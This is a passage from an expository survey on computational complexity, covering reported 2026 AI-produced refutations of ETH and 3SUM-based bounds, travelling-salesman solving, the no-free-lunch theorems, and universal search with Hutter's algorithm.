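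The damage to conditional bounds is greater. For decades, researchers had translated 3SUM into other problems to show that those problems need quadratic time. *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) points out that a family of such bounds in geometry no longer has a basis. The translations remain valid, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams used them in the other direction. A translation of A into B, originally proved to show that B is hard, gives an algorithm for A once B turns out to be easier than expected.

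The result for satisfiability is more dramatic on paper. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms for k-SAT that take

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps, where O(…) hides a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts both ETH and SETH.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one version of OpenAI's method with a small example. It has three yes/no variables and the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", which five of the eight combinations satisfy. The clauses share x₂, so we cannot count their solutions separately. To find the total, the method replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T) · x₂ + T · x₃, where T is a number we can choose. At T = 1, the second clause mentions only x₃, so the problem splits into two independent parts with 3 and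 1 solutions, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. As T varies, the count follows a straight line, and a separate calculation gives its slope as −2. The count at T = 0, which is the original problem, is therefore 3 + 2 = 5. On large formulas the line becomes a curve, and the step that takes the most computation is finding its slope and higher rates of change at the values of T where the problem almost splits.

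None of this makes actual formulas easier to solve. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every combination only if the number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion digits to write in binary, and a formula that large is too long for anyone to write down.

According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a Lean check confirmed a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising a human review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he had long been sceptical of the hypothesis. The verdict was still pending on 7 November, when *Exponential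 Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) appeared.

If the refutations stand, many exponential lower bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the satisfiability hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which is weaker than ETH and consistent with the new algorithms. For the travelling salesman problem on n points in a plane, ETH excluded any algorithm whose step count has an exponent that grows more slowly than √n. SH still excludes an exponent of n^(0.5−ε) for any ε > 0.

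Some polynomial lower bounds are also still supported. A dominating set is a group of points in a network such that every point outside the group is linked to at least one point in it. For k ≥ 7, the best algorithms for finding a dominating set of k points in a network of n points take about nᵏ steps, hardly better than trying every group of k points. The claim that no algorithm is much faster used to rest on SETH. Chukhin notes that it now rests on the orthogonal vectors conjecture, and he proves it without assuming any conjecture for circuits with a fixed number of layers.

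The new k-SAT algorithms don't affect P ≠ NP, because they are very far from polynomial. But experts had failed for decades to beat these exponents and were wrong about at least two of them. A conditional bound of n² or n³ is therefore weaker evidence that no faster algorithm exists than it seemed in early 2026, although the known improvements are too small to matter in practice.

### What the bounds leave open: the travelling salesman

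If P ≠ NP, no algorithm finds the shortest tour in polynomial time on every instance. In *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, Cook complains that people commonly take this to mean that nobody can solve realistic instances. The IBS Discrete Mathematics Group's announcement of one of his talks quotes a *Washington Post* article that put the time needed for 22 cities at 1,000 years. Listing every tour would take roughly that long, since 22 cities have about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tours and checking a billion a second takes about 800 years.

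Specialised software does much better. University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports a shortest walking tour of 383 mountain peaks, which a desktop computer found and proved optimal in 0.88 seconds. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes how Cook and Keld Helsgaun later solved an instance with 81,998 bars, starting from a table of 3.36 billion walking times. The round trip takes 178 days on foot. The largest solved instance in University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tours*, from 2006, has 85,900 locations from a chip-design problem.

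Two programs get these results without listing every tour. Helsgaun's program, LKH, finds a very good tour by repeatedly swapping a few links for shorter ones. Concorde then solves a linear program that allows fractional links as well as real tours. Since real tours are among the options, the minimum can't be longer than the shortest tour. Concorde raises this minimum by adding inequalities that every real tour satisfies, and splits the problem into cases when it runs out of useful ones. If the minimum reaches the length of the tour that LKH found, that tour is the shortest.

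The processor time this takes varies a lot between instances. University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* lists 250 years for 49,687 British pubs in 2018, and 97 years for 57,912 Dutch monuments in 2021. Better methods may account for part of that difference. The instances come from real maps and the team chose to attempt them, so the records do not show that typical instances of this size are easy. A proof of P ≠ NP would also leave open whether typical instances of NP-hard problems are hard.

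Accepting a slightly longer tour saves far more steps. For an instance with about 1.9 million places around the world, University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* gives a tour that is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest one. Nobody knows the shortest tour, but the linear program gives a lower limit on its length, which is enough to calculate this percentage.

Approximation does not always help. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, finding a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest is as hard as the Hamiltonian circuit problem. That problem can be turned into a tour problem by giving linked points a distance of 1 and all other pairs an enormous distance. A tour of even roughly the right length then has to use only links, so it is a Hamiltonian circuit. Distances on a road map cannot be set this way, because a detour through a third town is never shorter than the shortest direct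 route. Some other problems are hard to approximate even without such tricks. Brunner and colleagues show that, under SH, getting within a certain fixed percentage of the maximum number of satisfiable clauses in a 3-SAT formula also takes nearly exponential time.

Sometimes a problem is exponential only in a quantity that is small. Suppose we want k points in a network that together touch every link. An algorithm can pick any untouched link. One of its two ends must be chosen, so the algorithm tries each in turn, and repeats this until it has chosen k points or no untouched links remain. This gives at most 2ᵏ combinations, however large the network is. For k = 20 that is about a million, whereas a network of 1,000 points has more than 10⁴¹ groups of 20. Brunner and colleagues therefore state their bound for this problem in terms of k rather than the number of points.

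### How many problems need more than linear time?

In 1949, Claude Shannon proved that almost every yes/no question about n bits needs a circuit with on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) such questions and far fewer small circuits. But almost all of these questions are random tables of answers with no short description, so nobody would ever ask them.

Few of the problems people ask about have been proved to need more than a certain number of steps. Among those that have, generalised chess needs exponential time, and black-box search among N candidates needs a number of tests proportional to N. Some problems need more than linear time because the answer is long. In a network of n points with only a few links each, the list of shortest distances between all pairs of points has about n² entries, which makes it much longer than the description of the network.

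New proofs may soon be added to this list. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI presented a proof that the smallest possible exponent for multiplying two n-by-n matrices is 2.25, meaning that it takes n^2.25 arithmetic operations, up to slower-growing factors. The matrices have about n² entries, so the number of steps for one of the most widely used operations in computing would have to grow faster than the size of the input. OpenAI and Anthropic also each presented a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It would mean that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, which counts the ways to assign n workers to n tasks they are qualified for. The companies have formalised the main claims in Lean, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review of the VP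 ≠ VNP proofs by independent mathematicians.

Nearly all experts believe that thousands of NP-hard problems in scheduling, routing and design need more than polynomial time, but this is still unproven. For many everyday problems with quadratic or cubic algorithms, such as those in geometry that depended on 3SUM, the best possible exponent is now unknown. So it is reasonable to assume that many useful problem classes have superlinear worst cases, and that many have exponential or nearly exponential ones. None of these bounds show how often people meet instances close to the worst case.

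## The no-free-lunch theorems

Worst-case bounds depend on the hardest instance of each size, whereas the no-free-lunch theorems concern an average over all possible problems. On that average, every method of search, or of learning from examples, performs equally well, so neither a general-purpose solver nor a specialised algorithm could do better than random guessing. However, the proofs need conditions that ordinary problems rarely meet.

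### Why all search methods tie

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves the theorem for optimisation, the search for a candidate with the best possible value. In its model, a problem is a function f that gives each candidate in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. A search method tests one candidate at a time, learns its value, and uses all the results so far to choose the next. It never tests the same candidate twice, and it has no other information about f.

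Let V(f, m, A) be the list of values that method A finds in its first m tests on problem f. Let s be any score that depends only on this list, such as the highest value in it. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the theorem in a form equivalent to this one: for any two methods A and B, any m and any score k,

number of f with s(V(f, m, A)) = k  =  number of f with s(V(f, m, B)) = k.

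Both methods therefore get each score equally often. If the goal is a high value, hill climbing, which moves to the best neighbouring candidate, does no better on average than a method that always moves to the worst one.

An example with three candidates, a, b and c, shows this. Each candidate has the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. The table gives the number of tests that each of two search orders needs to find a 1.

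| Values at a, b, c | Order a, b, c | Order c, b, a |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find a 1 on the first test in four cases, on the second in two, and on the third in one. In the remaining case there is no 1 to find. Changing the order partway through doesn't help. If a turns out to be 0, four functions are still possible. b is 1 in two of them and c is 1 in two, so there is no reason to test one before the other.

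The general proof repeats this step. After m tests, the untested candidates can still have any values, which leaves |Y|^(|X|−m) possible functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. At every untested candidate, each value in Y occurs in 1/|Y| of these functions, so the choice of the next candidate does not affect how often each value turns up. Every method therefore produces each list of m values on exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions.

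The theorem shows that methods have equal average performance, but one method can still beat another on more problems than it loses. Suppose exactly one of the three candidates has the value 1. Testing in the order a, b, c finds it in 1, 2 or 3 tests, depending on whether it is at a, b or c, while the order c, a, b takes 2, 3 or 1. Both orders average two tests, but the first is faster by one test on two of the three problems and slower by two tests on the other. Wolpert and Macready point out that such head-to-head differences are compatible with their theorem.

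### Which sets of problems produce a tie

If the values never rise from a to c, only 000, 100, 110 and 111 remain. No order can succeed on 000. On the other three, the order a, b, c always needs one test, while the order c, b, a needs three, two and one respectively, or two on average. Restricting the problems in this way therefore lets the first order succeed with half as many tests on average as the second.

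Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly which sets of equally likely problems still produce a tie. As Igel and Toussaint explain, all methods tie on every score if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. A set is closed if, for every function in it, it also contains every function made by rearranging that function's values among the candidates. For example, {100, 010, 001} is closed, but the set of functions that never rise is not, because it contains 100 but not 010.

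*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) gives the reason why closure is enough. A searcher might know how many of the untested candidates have each value, but every arrangement of those values is still equally likely. For a closed set in which every function has n best candidates, Igel and Toussaint quote the average number of tests needed to find one:

(|X| + 1) / (n + 1).

With n = 1, this is the black-box average of about half the candidates.

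Igel and Toussaint prove that all methods tie even when some problems are more likely than others, as long as any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. For instance, someone could know that functions with two 1s are ten times as common as functions with one, and still have no reason to begin at a rather than c. A distribution can favour a method only if it gives different probabilities to some arrangements of the same values, so showing that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to show that one method is better.

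Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions in the three-candidate example are closed. With ten candidates and two values, the proportion is about one in 10³⁰⁵. But nobody chooses sets of problems at random, so Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, also argue from the structure of practical problems. In most applications, some candidates are neighbours, and neighbours have related values. If the values of neighbours never differ by the largest possible amount, the set is not closed, because some rearrangement puts the highest value next to the lowest.

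Travelling salesman problems are not closed under permutation, so a good method for them can beat random search. Twenty-two cities have 231 distances between them, and these determine the lengths of all 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tours. If we shuffled the lengths among the tours, almost certainly no table of distances would produce the result. This lack of closure guarantees that methods differ on some measure of performance, but it does not show which method is better or by how much.

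### The cost is in tests, not computing steps

Wolpert and Macready count the different candidates a method tests and leave out its running time. They describe their approach as complementary to complexity theory. A method that tests candidates in alphabetical order and one that calculates for a year before each test count as equally good if they find the same values. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore cannot show that a problem takes exponential time, or that a specialised algorithm would solve it in fewer steps.

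The theorems also exclude any method that uses information about the problem beyond the values of the candidates it has tested. Wolpert and Macready give the example of branch and bound, which discards a group of candidates together when the part they share already has too high a cost. Gaussian elimination is also excluded, because it works on the equations themselves and never tests a combination of values. Its exponential advantage on parity equations therefore neither contradicts the theorems nor follows from them.

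Even some ordinary search methods fall outside the no-free-lunch theorems. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that methods that retest candidates can differ in performance on a closed set, since one may waste more tests than another. Wolpert and Macready avoid this by counting repeated tests of the same candidate only once.

### Learning from examples

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proved a similar result for supervised learning, in which a learner receives some cases with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of others. Only errors on unseen cases count, because the learner could get the labelled ones right by memorising them.

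Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version with a short proof. Assume that all ways of labelling the cases are equally likely and that there are |Y| possible labels. Then every learner's expected error rate on unseen cases is

(|Y| − 1) / |Y|,

which is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. The proof is that the labels of the examples provide no information about the others. If a learner knows that a and b both have the label 1, the possible labellings are 110 and 111, and c is 0 in one and 1 in the other. On this assumption, Lattimore and Hutter point out, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

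Wolpert gives the example of *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher withholds part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the withheld part. *Anti-cross-validation* follows the same steps but keeps the method that makes the most errors. Averaged over all possible target rules, the two procedures do equally well on unseen cases.

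The result holds if every wrong label is equally bad, but Wolpert noted in a working paper that some learners are better than others if the penalty is the square of the error. Suppose the labels 0, ½ and 1 are equally likely and the examples contain no information about which is correct. A learner that always predicts ½ has an average squared error of 1/6, while one that always predicts 0 has an average of 5/12.

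### Preferring simple explanations

Lattimore and Hutter object to the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Almost all labellings of a large set of cases have no pattern, so a uniform average is almost entirely an average over noise. They propose a *simplicity prior*, which gives each labelling f a weight of roughly 2^(−K(f)). Here K(f) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so each extra bit halves the weight. This prior favours labellings with structure of any kind, whatever their subject.

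With this weighting, some learner does better than chance. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for two labels when the total number of cases is large and the learner has seen all but a fixed number of them. The rule "every case has label 1" has a short program however many cases there are, so its weight stays above some fixed amount. A learner that guesses 1 whenever all its examples have label 1 does better than chance on that rule, and the other rules that fit such examples have too little total weight to cancel the gain.

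They call this result "extremely weak", since the gain could be tiny. They get stronger guarantees for a learner that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with its examples, but only if the examples are representative. In their illustration, the cases are the sixteen four-digit binary numbers, and the label is the first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight numbers, all its examples have the label 0. The simplest explanation is then that every label is 0, which is wrong for all eight remaining numbers. With examples chosen by coin tosses, the learner would probably find the right rule. However, this learner can't be fully implemented, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

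Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that this does not refute his theorem, because Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior and show that learners differ under it, which is consistent with the theorem. He is right about the logic. But the theorem does not rule out that a preference for simplicity suits every subject with some structure, and if it does, one learner with that preference can work in all of them.

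### Simple functions that are hard to search

Assuming simplicity helps less in search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, proved that some search methods also outperform others under a simplicity prior if there are enough candidates. They then proved that the advantage is limited, because a simple function can still have a maximum that is hard to find.

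Suppose that exactly one of a million candidates has the value 1 and the rest have 0. A program for this function needs about 20 bits for the position of the 1, plus a fixed overhead, whereas a typical function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of a million candidates needs about a million bits. But if every position is equally likely, any method needs about 500,000 tests on average to find the 1. The difficulty comes from the black box, which lets the method test candidates but not read the program. Someone who could read the program would find the position immediately.

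Everitt and colleagues call these needle-in-a-haystack functions. The simplicity prior gives at least a fixed fraction c of the weight they would have if they were the only problems. With N candidates, the expected number of tests is therefore at least

c · (N + 1) / 2.

The number of search steps grows in proportion to N whatever the method, so a preference for simplicity does not make black-box search efficient as N increases without limit.

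This may matter little in practice, because c may be very small. For a related bound, Everitt and colleagues mention a constant of order 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a search method whose program is 100 bits long. With a constant that small, the bound would not require even one test until there were about 10³⁰ candidates. Everitt and colleagues accept that search methods may still differ substantially in the number of tests they need.

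### Do real data and neural networks share a bias?

Whether real problems are simple in the right way is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real data from very different fields have similar structure, and that neural networks have an *inductive bias* towards that structure. An inductive bias is a set of assumptions that leads a learner to favour some explanations of its data over others. If this bias matches the structure of the data, a single type of network can learn in many fields.

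They first rule out the assumption that data are uniformly random. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after they shuffled the data. If the collection were uniformly random, the probability of compressing it to 393 megabytes would be less than one in 10^1,292,913,987. This result is unsurprising for text, and it doesn't show whether different kinds of data have the same structure.

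Their test with convolutional networks bears more directly on that. These networks are built for images and assume that nearby pixels are related. The team gave them tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turning each row into an image with one pixel per column. Nearby pixels in these images have no special relation, but the networks still predicted well. The trained networks could also be compressed to short descriptions, and a mathematical guarantee based on that shortness accounted for most of their accuracy. However, the team compared the networks with chance, not with the best methods for tables, so a general bias may be good enough to learn from a table but still not match a specialised method.

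Language models also assign higher probabilities to simpler sequences. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas. This effect was stronger in the larger models.

Part of this preference, possibly a very small part, exists before training. The team measured the complexity of 100-digit binary sequences generated by GPT-2, an earlier model. Complexity averaged 98.36 for uniformly random sequences, 98.00 for those from an untrained GPT-2 Large, and 46.34 for those from the trained model. With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between 98.36 and 98.00 is certainly not due to chance, but nearly all of the reduction came from training on text. On ten-digit sequences, untrained models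 showed a clearer preference for repetition.

Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the idea that a person must pick a suitable learner for each problem. They calculate that if a program chooses whichever of 100 million models makes the fewest errors on 20,000 withheld examples, then with more than 99% probability the chosen model's error rate on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its rate on the withheld ones. This is consistent with Wolpert's tie between cross-validation and its opposite, because the guarantee limits the gap between the two error rates without ensuring that any of the models is good. If the labels were random, for example, the best of 100 million guessers would get about 48% of the withheld examples and 50% of the new ones wrong, which satisfies the guarantee.

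In another experiment, they combined GoogLeNet, a small image classifier that does well on small collections of images, with ViT-B/16, a larger one that does well on large collections. The combination takes a weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty for relying on the larger network. The table gives the percentage of test images each system classified correctly. The two CIFAR collections are much smaller than ImageNet.

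| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| Combination | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |

The combination matches the better network on two collections and scores about three points lower on CIFAR-100. When the team replaced ViT-B/16 with another large network, this gap disappeared, but the combination did slightly worse than the new network on ImageNet. One system can therefore do nearly as well as the right specialist each time, without anyone choosing between them. However, it has to run both networks, and accuracy figures don't measure the extra computation.

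Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should have no role in debates about how to build learners. They acknowledge that several of their experiments are only proofs of concept and that their findings may not hold for every dataset. Their evidence against the uniform assumption is strong, and they have reasonably good evidence that one bias is useful across many fields, but it does not establish that the same bias is best in each field.

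### Failure without averages

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows, without any averaging assumption, that no learner succeeds on everything. In its simplest setting, a predictor receives an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and predicts each digit before it appears. The predictor learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

Suppose a predictor's last mistake on some sequence is at digit 1,000. Every later digit then equals the prediction, so the first 1,000 digits determine the rest. Each sequence that the predictor learns therefore corresponds to a finite string of digits. We can number all the finite strings 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are too many infinite sequences to number. In this sense, every predictor fails on far more sequences than it learns. A second predictor that always makes the opposite prediction learns an entirely different set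 of sequences.

Belot proves similar results for more lenient standards. If mistakes may continue for ever but must become vanishingly rare, a predictor can learn uncountably many sequences, but they still form a negligible set in a precise topological sense. An adapted version of this result holds when both the predictor and the source of the sequence must be computer programs. That version is more relevant to AI systems, since most infinite sequences cannot be generated by any program.

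The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown how to construct, for any program that predicts digits, a sequence that the program always gets wrong. Each digit is the opposite of the program's prediction. A second program can generate this sequence by running the first and reversing its predictions. Belot quotes Putnam's conclusion that there can be no cleverest learning machine.

But Putnam also observed that another machine can learn everything T learns and this sequence as well. The new machine predicts the troublesome sequence until a digit disagrees with it, then copies T's predictions. On any sequence that T can learn, the new machine makes at most one more mistake than T. No predictor is complete, but a predictor can be made broader without losing the ability to learn anything it could learn before. The troublesome sequence is also unlikely to arise by accident, because it is defined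 by T's entire program.

### Wolpert's own reading

Wolpert does not believe that all problems are equally likely. In his 2020 chapter, he describes the uniform average as a tool for studying other distributions, and considers a formula for performance more fundamental than the tie. Let P(f) be the probability of meeting problem f, and let D(f) be 1 if method A achieves score k on f and 0 if it does not. The probability that A achieves k is then

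Σ P(f) · D(f),

where the sum is over all problems. P depends only on the world and D only on the method, so performance depends on how well the two are aligned. If 100, 110 and 111 each have probability ⅓, a search that starts at a finds a 1 at its first test with probability 1, and a search that starts at c does so with probability ⅓. Wolpert presumes that the enormous research effort on the travelling salesman problem has produced algorithms aligned with the instances that interest researchers.

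Wolpert adds that allowing P to be non-uniform does not justify any particular method. Averaged over all possible distributions, the methods again perform equally well. Even cross-validation lacks a formal justification, because nobody has stated precisely what it assumes about the world. He finds it remarkable that scientists almost never argue about this assumption, when they argue about most others in machine learning.

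This reading is compatible with most of what Goldblum and colleagues found. They provide evidence about P, and Wolpert insists that any claim for a method needs such evidence. A general-purpose solver has to be aligned with a broader group of problems than a specialised algorithm does. In black-box search, this breadth adds tests only when different problems require different choices before the solver can tell from the results which problem it faces. The theorems do not determine how many tests it adds for the problems people actually have.

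## Universal search and the price of generality

In black-box search, a solver can only test candidates. A single method called *universal search* applies when the solver can also read the problem and a program can check proposed solutions. On any such problem, it takes at most a constant factor longer than the best specialised algorithm, however large the instance. The factor is usually enormous, and much of the later work is about reducing it.

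In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin proved that several well-known problems are as hard as every other problem of their type, and sketched universal search. He later recalled that the idea grew out of Andrei Kolmogorov's work on measuring the information in a string by the length of a program.

### Running every program at once

Universal search needs a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether a proposed solution is correct. Given an instance x, the search goes as follows:

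1. List all programs in some programming language, written in binary.
2. Run them all in parallel on x, giving each program p a share 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the time, where ℓ(p) is its length in bits.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, run the verifier on it, using that program's share of the time.
4. Stop at the first output that the verifier accepts.

The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example, get shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Most programs in the full list are useless and some never stop, but none can use more than its share.

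Let A be the best specialised algorithm for the problem. Its *description length* ℓ(A) is the number of bits in the program that expresses it, and T_A(x) is the number of steps it needs on x, including the verifier's check. After t steps of the whole search, A has had 2^(−ℓ(A)) · t of them. It finishes when this number reaches T_A(x), which happens at t = 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x). Another program may succeed sooner, so the step count of universal search satisfies

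T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x).

For example, if the program 110 solves the problem in five steps, the search takes at most 8 × 5 = 40 steps, even though nobody knows in advance which program will succeed.

A real computer cannot run infinitely many programs in parallel. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes a version that sets a time limit T and runs each program p for at most 2^(−ℓ(p)) · T steps. If no program solves the problem, it doubles T and starts again. Repeating earlier runs and overshooting the necessary limit can together multiply the bound by up to four. In the example, T has to reach 64, and all the rounds take at most 127 steps in total.

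### What the constant factor costs

The factor 2^ℓ(A) does not depend on x, so universal search has the same growth rate as the specialised algorithm. Gaussian elimination solves n parity equations in about n³ steps, so universal search solves them in at most a constant times n³, without any built-in rule for adding equations. If P equals NP, universal search already finds short travelling salesman tours in polynomial time whenever they exist. So for problems with a fast verifier, a general solver can match the growth rate of every specialised algorithm. It could still be far too slow to use, as the table shows for an algorithm that takes one millisecond.

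| Description length of A | Factor | Bound for universal search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 50 bits | about 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and few useful programs are that short. Schmidhuber quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2^500 finite." The better growth rate may help only on problems too large for either method to solve in practice. If A has 100 bits and takes n³ steps, the bound for universal search stays above the 2ⁿ steps of trying every combination until n = 121. At that size, both would take more than 10¹⁹ years on the billion-step machine.

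The slowdown is much smaller when the choice is among a few good methods instead of all programs. Schmidhuber mentions software designers who must pick one of two ways to explore a set of possible plans. Running both in parallel takes at most about twice as long as running the better one. Similarly, a system with 1,000 specialised algorithms, and no information about which one suits the problem, can run them all in parallel with a slowdown of a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits.

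A solver like this does not violate any no-free-lunch theorem, though it seems likely to, as Achille and Soatto (2025) remark in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. Its programs read the instance, which the black-box model forbids. The bound is also not useful for problems without a pattern. If the answers form a random table of N bits, any program that reproduces the table must be about N bits long, so the factor is about 2^N.

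In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) studied whether the running time of universal search could grow polynomially with program length instead of exponentially. A short argument suggests that it cannot if the guarantee must cover every instance. If a tour of at most 500 kilometres through n cities exists, then so does a program that prints it. That program has on the order of n log n bits and finishes almost at once. If the growth were polynomial, universal search would find the tour in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

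Universal search never stops on an instance that has no solution. The pigeonhole formulas have no solution, so it would have to search for a proof of that instead, with a proof checker as the verifier. A slow verifier also slows the whole search, since the time bound includes checking time.

### Hutter's algorithm

Universal search spends only a small share of its running time on the right program, and it repeats this waste on every new instance. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the slowdown to a factor of 5 by searching for proofs that a program works on every instance. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that this is feasible because a computer can list all the proofs of a formal system one after another.

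The algorithm starts from a specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it. Three processes then run in parallel:

- The first, with 10% of the time, goes through all proofs in order of length. When a proof shows that some program p always gives the same answer as the specification, and never takes more than t(x) steps on instance x, the process adds p and t to a list.
- The second, also with 10%, calculates the time bounds on the list for the current instance and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
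- The third, with 80%, runs the program that currently has the lowest bound, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, and changes to a better program between rounds if there is one. The algorithm stops when a program finishes.

For any program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c,

where s(x) is the time needed to calculate t(x), and d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 arises because the doubling rounds can add up to four times t(x), and the process that runs them has only 80% of the time (4 / 0.8 = 5). For a bound such as n³, calculating t(x) is quick, so on large instances the first term dominates.

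Most of the overhead is now in c, which is at least of order 2 to the power of the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, c exceeds 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter points out that the search through proofs does not depend on x, so a computer that saves its progress has to do the search only once. Even one search is infeasible, because Schmidhuber cites a physical limit of about 10⁵¹ operations a second for a one-kilogram computer, and at that rate 10³⁰⁰ steps would take about 10²⁴⁹ seconds.

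Hutter's main example is matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ operations for n × n matrices, and faster methods are known. Given only the schoolbook method as a specification, his algorithm would take at most about five times as long as any provably correct method with a quickly computable time bound, once the matrices are large enough. Universal search does not suit this problem, because the quickest check Hutter knew of takes about as long as the multiplication. His own algorithm does not need to check outputs, because it relies on a prior proof that the method is correct for every input.

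The factor of 5 applies only if there is a proof that the program is correct on every input, and a proof of a time bound that is quick to calculate. Many textbook algorithms meet these conditions. For SAT solvers, researchers can prove that the answers are correct but have no good formula for the running time on industrial problems. One can still run the solver and use its actual running time as the bound, but then s(x) is about as large as t(x). The factor rises to 5 + d, where d is exponential in the length of the program, as in universal search. Hutter's theorem gives no guarantee for tasks that nobody can specify precisely.

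Hutter also proves that the fastest program for a function is among the shortest that compute it. This program combines his algorithm with the shortest specification provably equivalent to the original, so it is only a fixed number of bits longer than that specification. A longer program cannot improve the growth rate and saves at most a finite number of steps. But that number can be as large as c, which is why people still write long specialised programs.

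### Problems without a fastest algorithm

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no best specialist algorithm, so a general solver cannot always be compared with one. For any computable degree of improvement, such as a reduction from T steps to log T, Blum constructed a problem for which every program can be improved on by another that is faster by this degree on all but finitely many inputs, so the sequence of faster programs never ends. In the logarithmic case, even the fast programs must take astronomically many steps.

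An algorithm within a factor of 5 of all its competitors would contradict Blum's theorem, which says that for some problems every program can be replaced by a much faster one. Hutter avoids the contradiction by ignoring programs without proofs, and Blum's endless series of faster programs must include some of these. Levin's bound is consistent with the theorem because it includes the time to check an answer, and on Blum's problems checking must take about as long as universal search itself. Blum's problems, like the one used to prove the time hierarchy theorem, were constructed for the proof, so his theorem is a weak objection to comparing solvers on ordinary tasks.

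### Lowering the price with experience

The shares of time in universal search do not have to depend on program length. If each program p gets a share P(p), with the shares adding up to at most 1, the same derivation gives

T_U(x) ≤ T_A(x) / P(A).

A solver becomes faster if it gives larger shares of its running time to programs that are likely to work. Solomonoff proposed this kind of search for two very broad classes of AI problems in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), which first appeared in the 1980s. He noted that a solver can get the probabilities from experience with earlier problems, because solutions often have parts in common.

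Suppose a 60-bit subroutine often appears in successful programs, and the solver gives it a 10-bit name. A new program that uses the subroutine once becomes 50 bits shorter, and the bound on the time to find it falls by a factor of about 10¹⁵. But the name takes 1/1,024 of the probability at each point where a program could use it, so a program of 100 instructions that doesn't use the subroutine takes about 10% longer to find.

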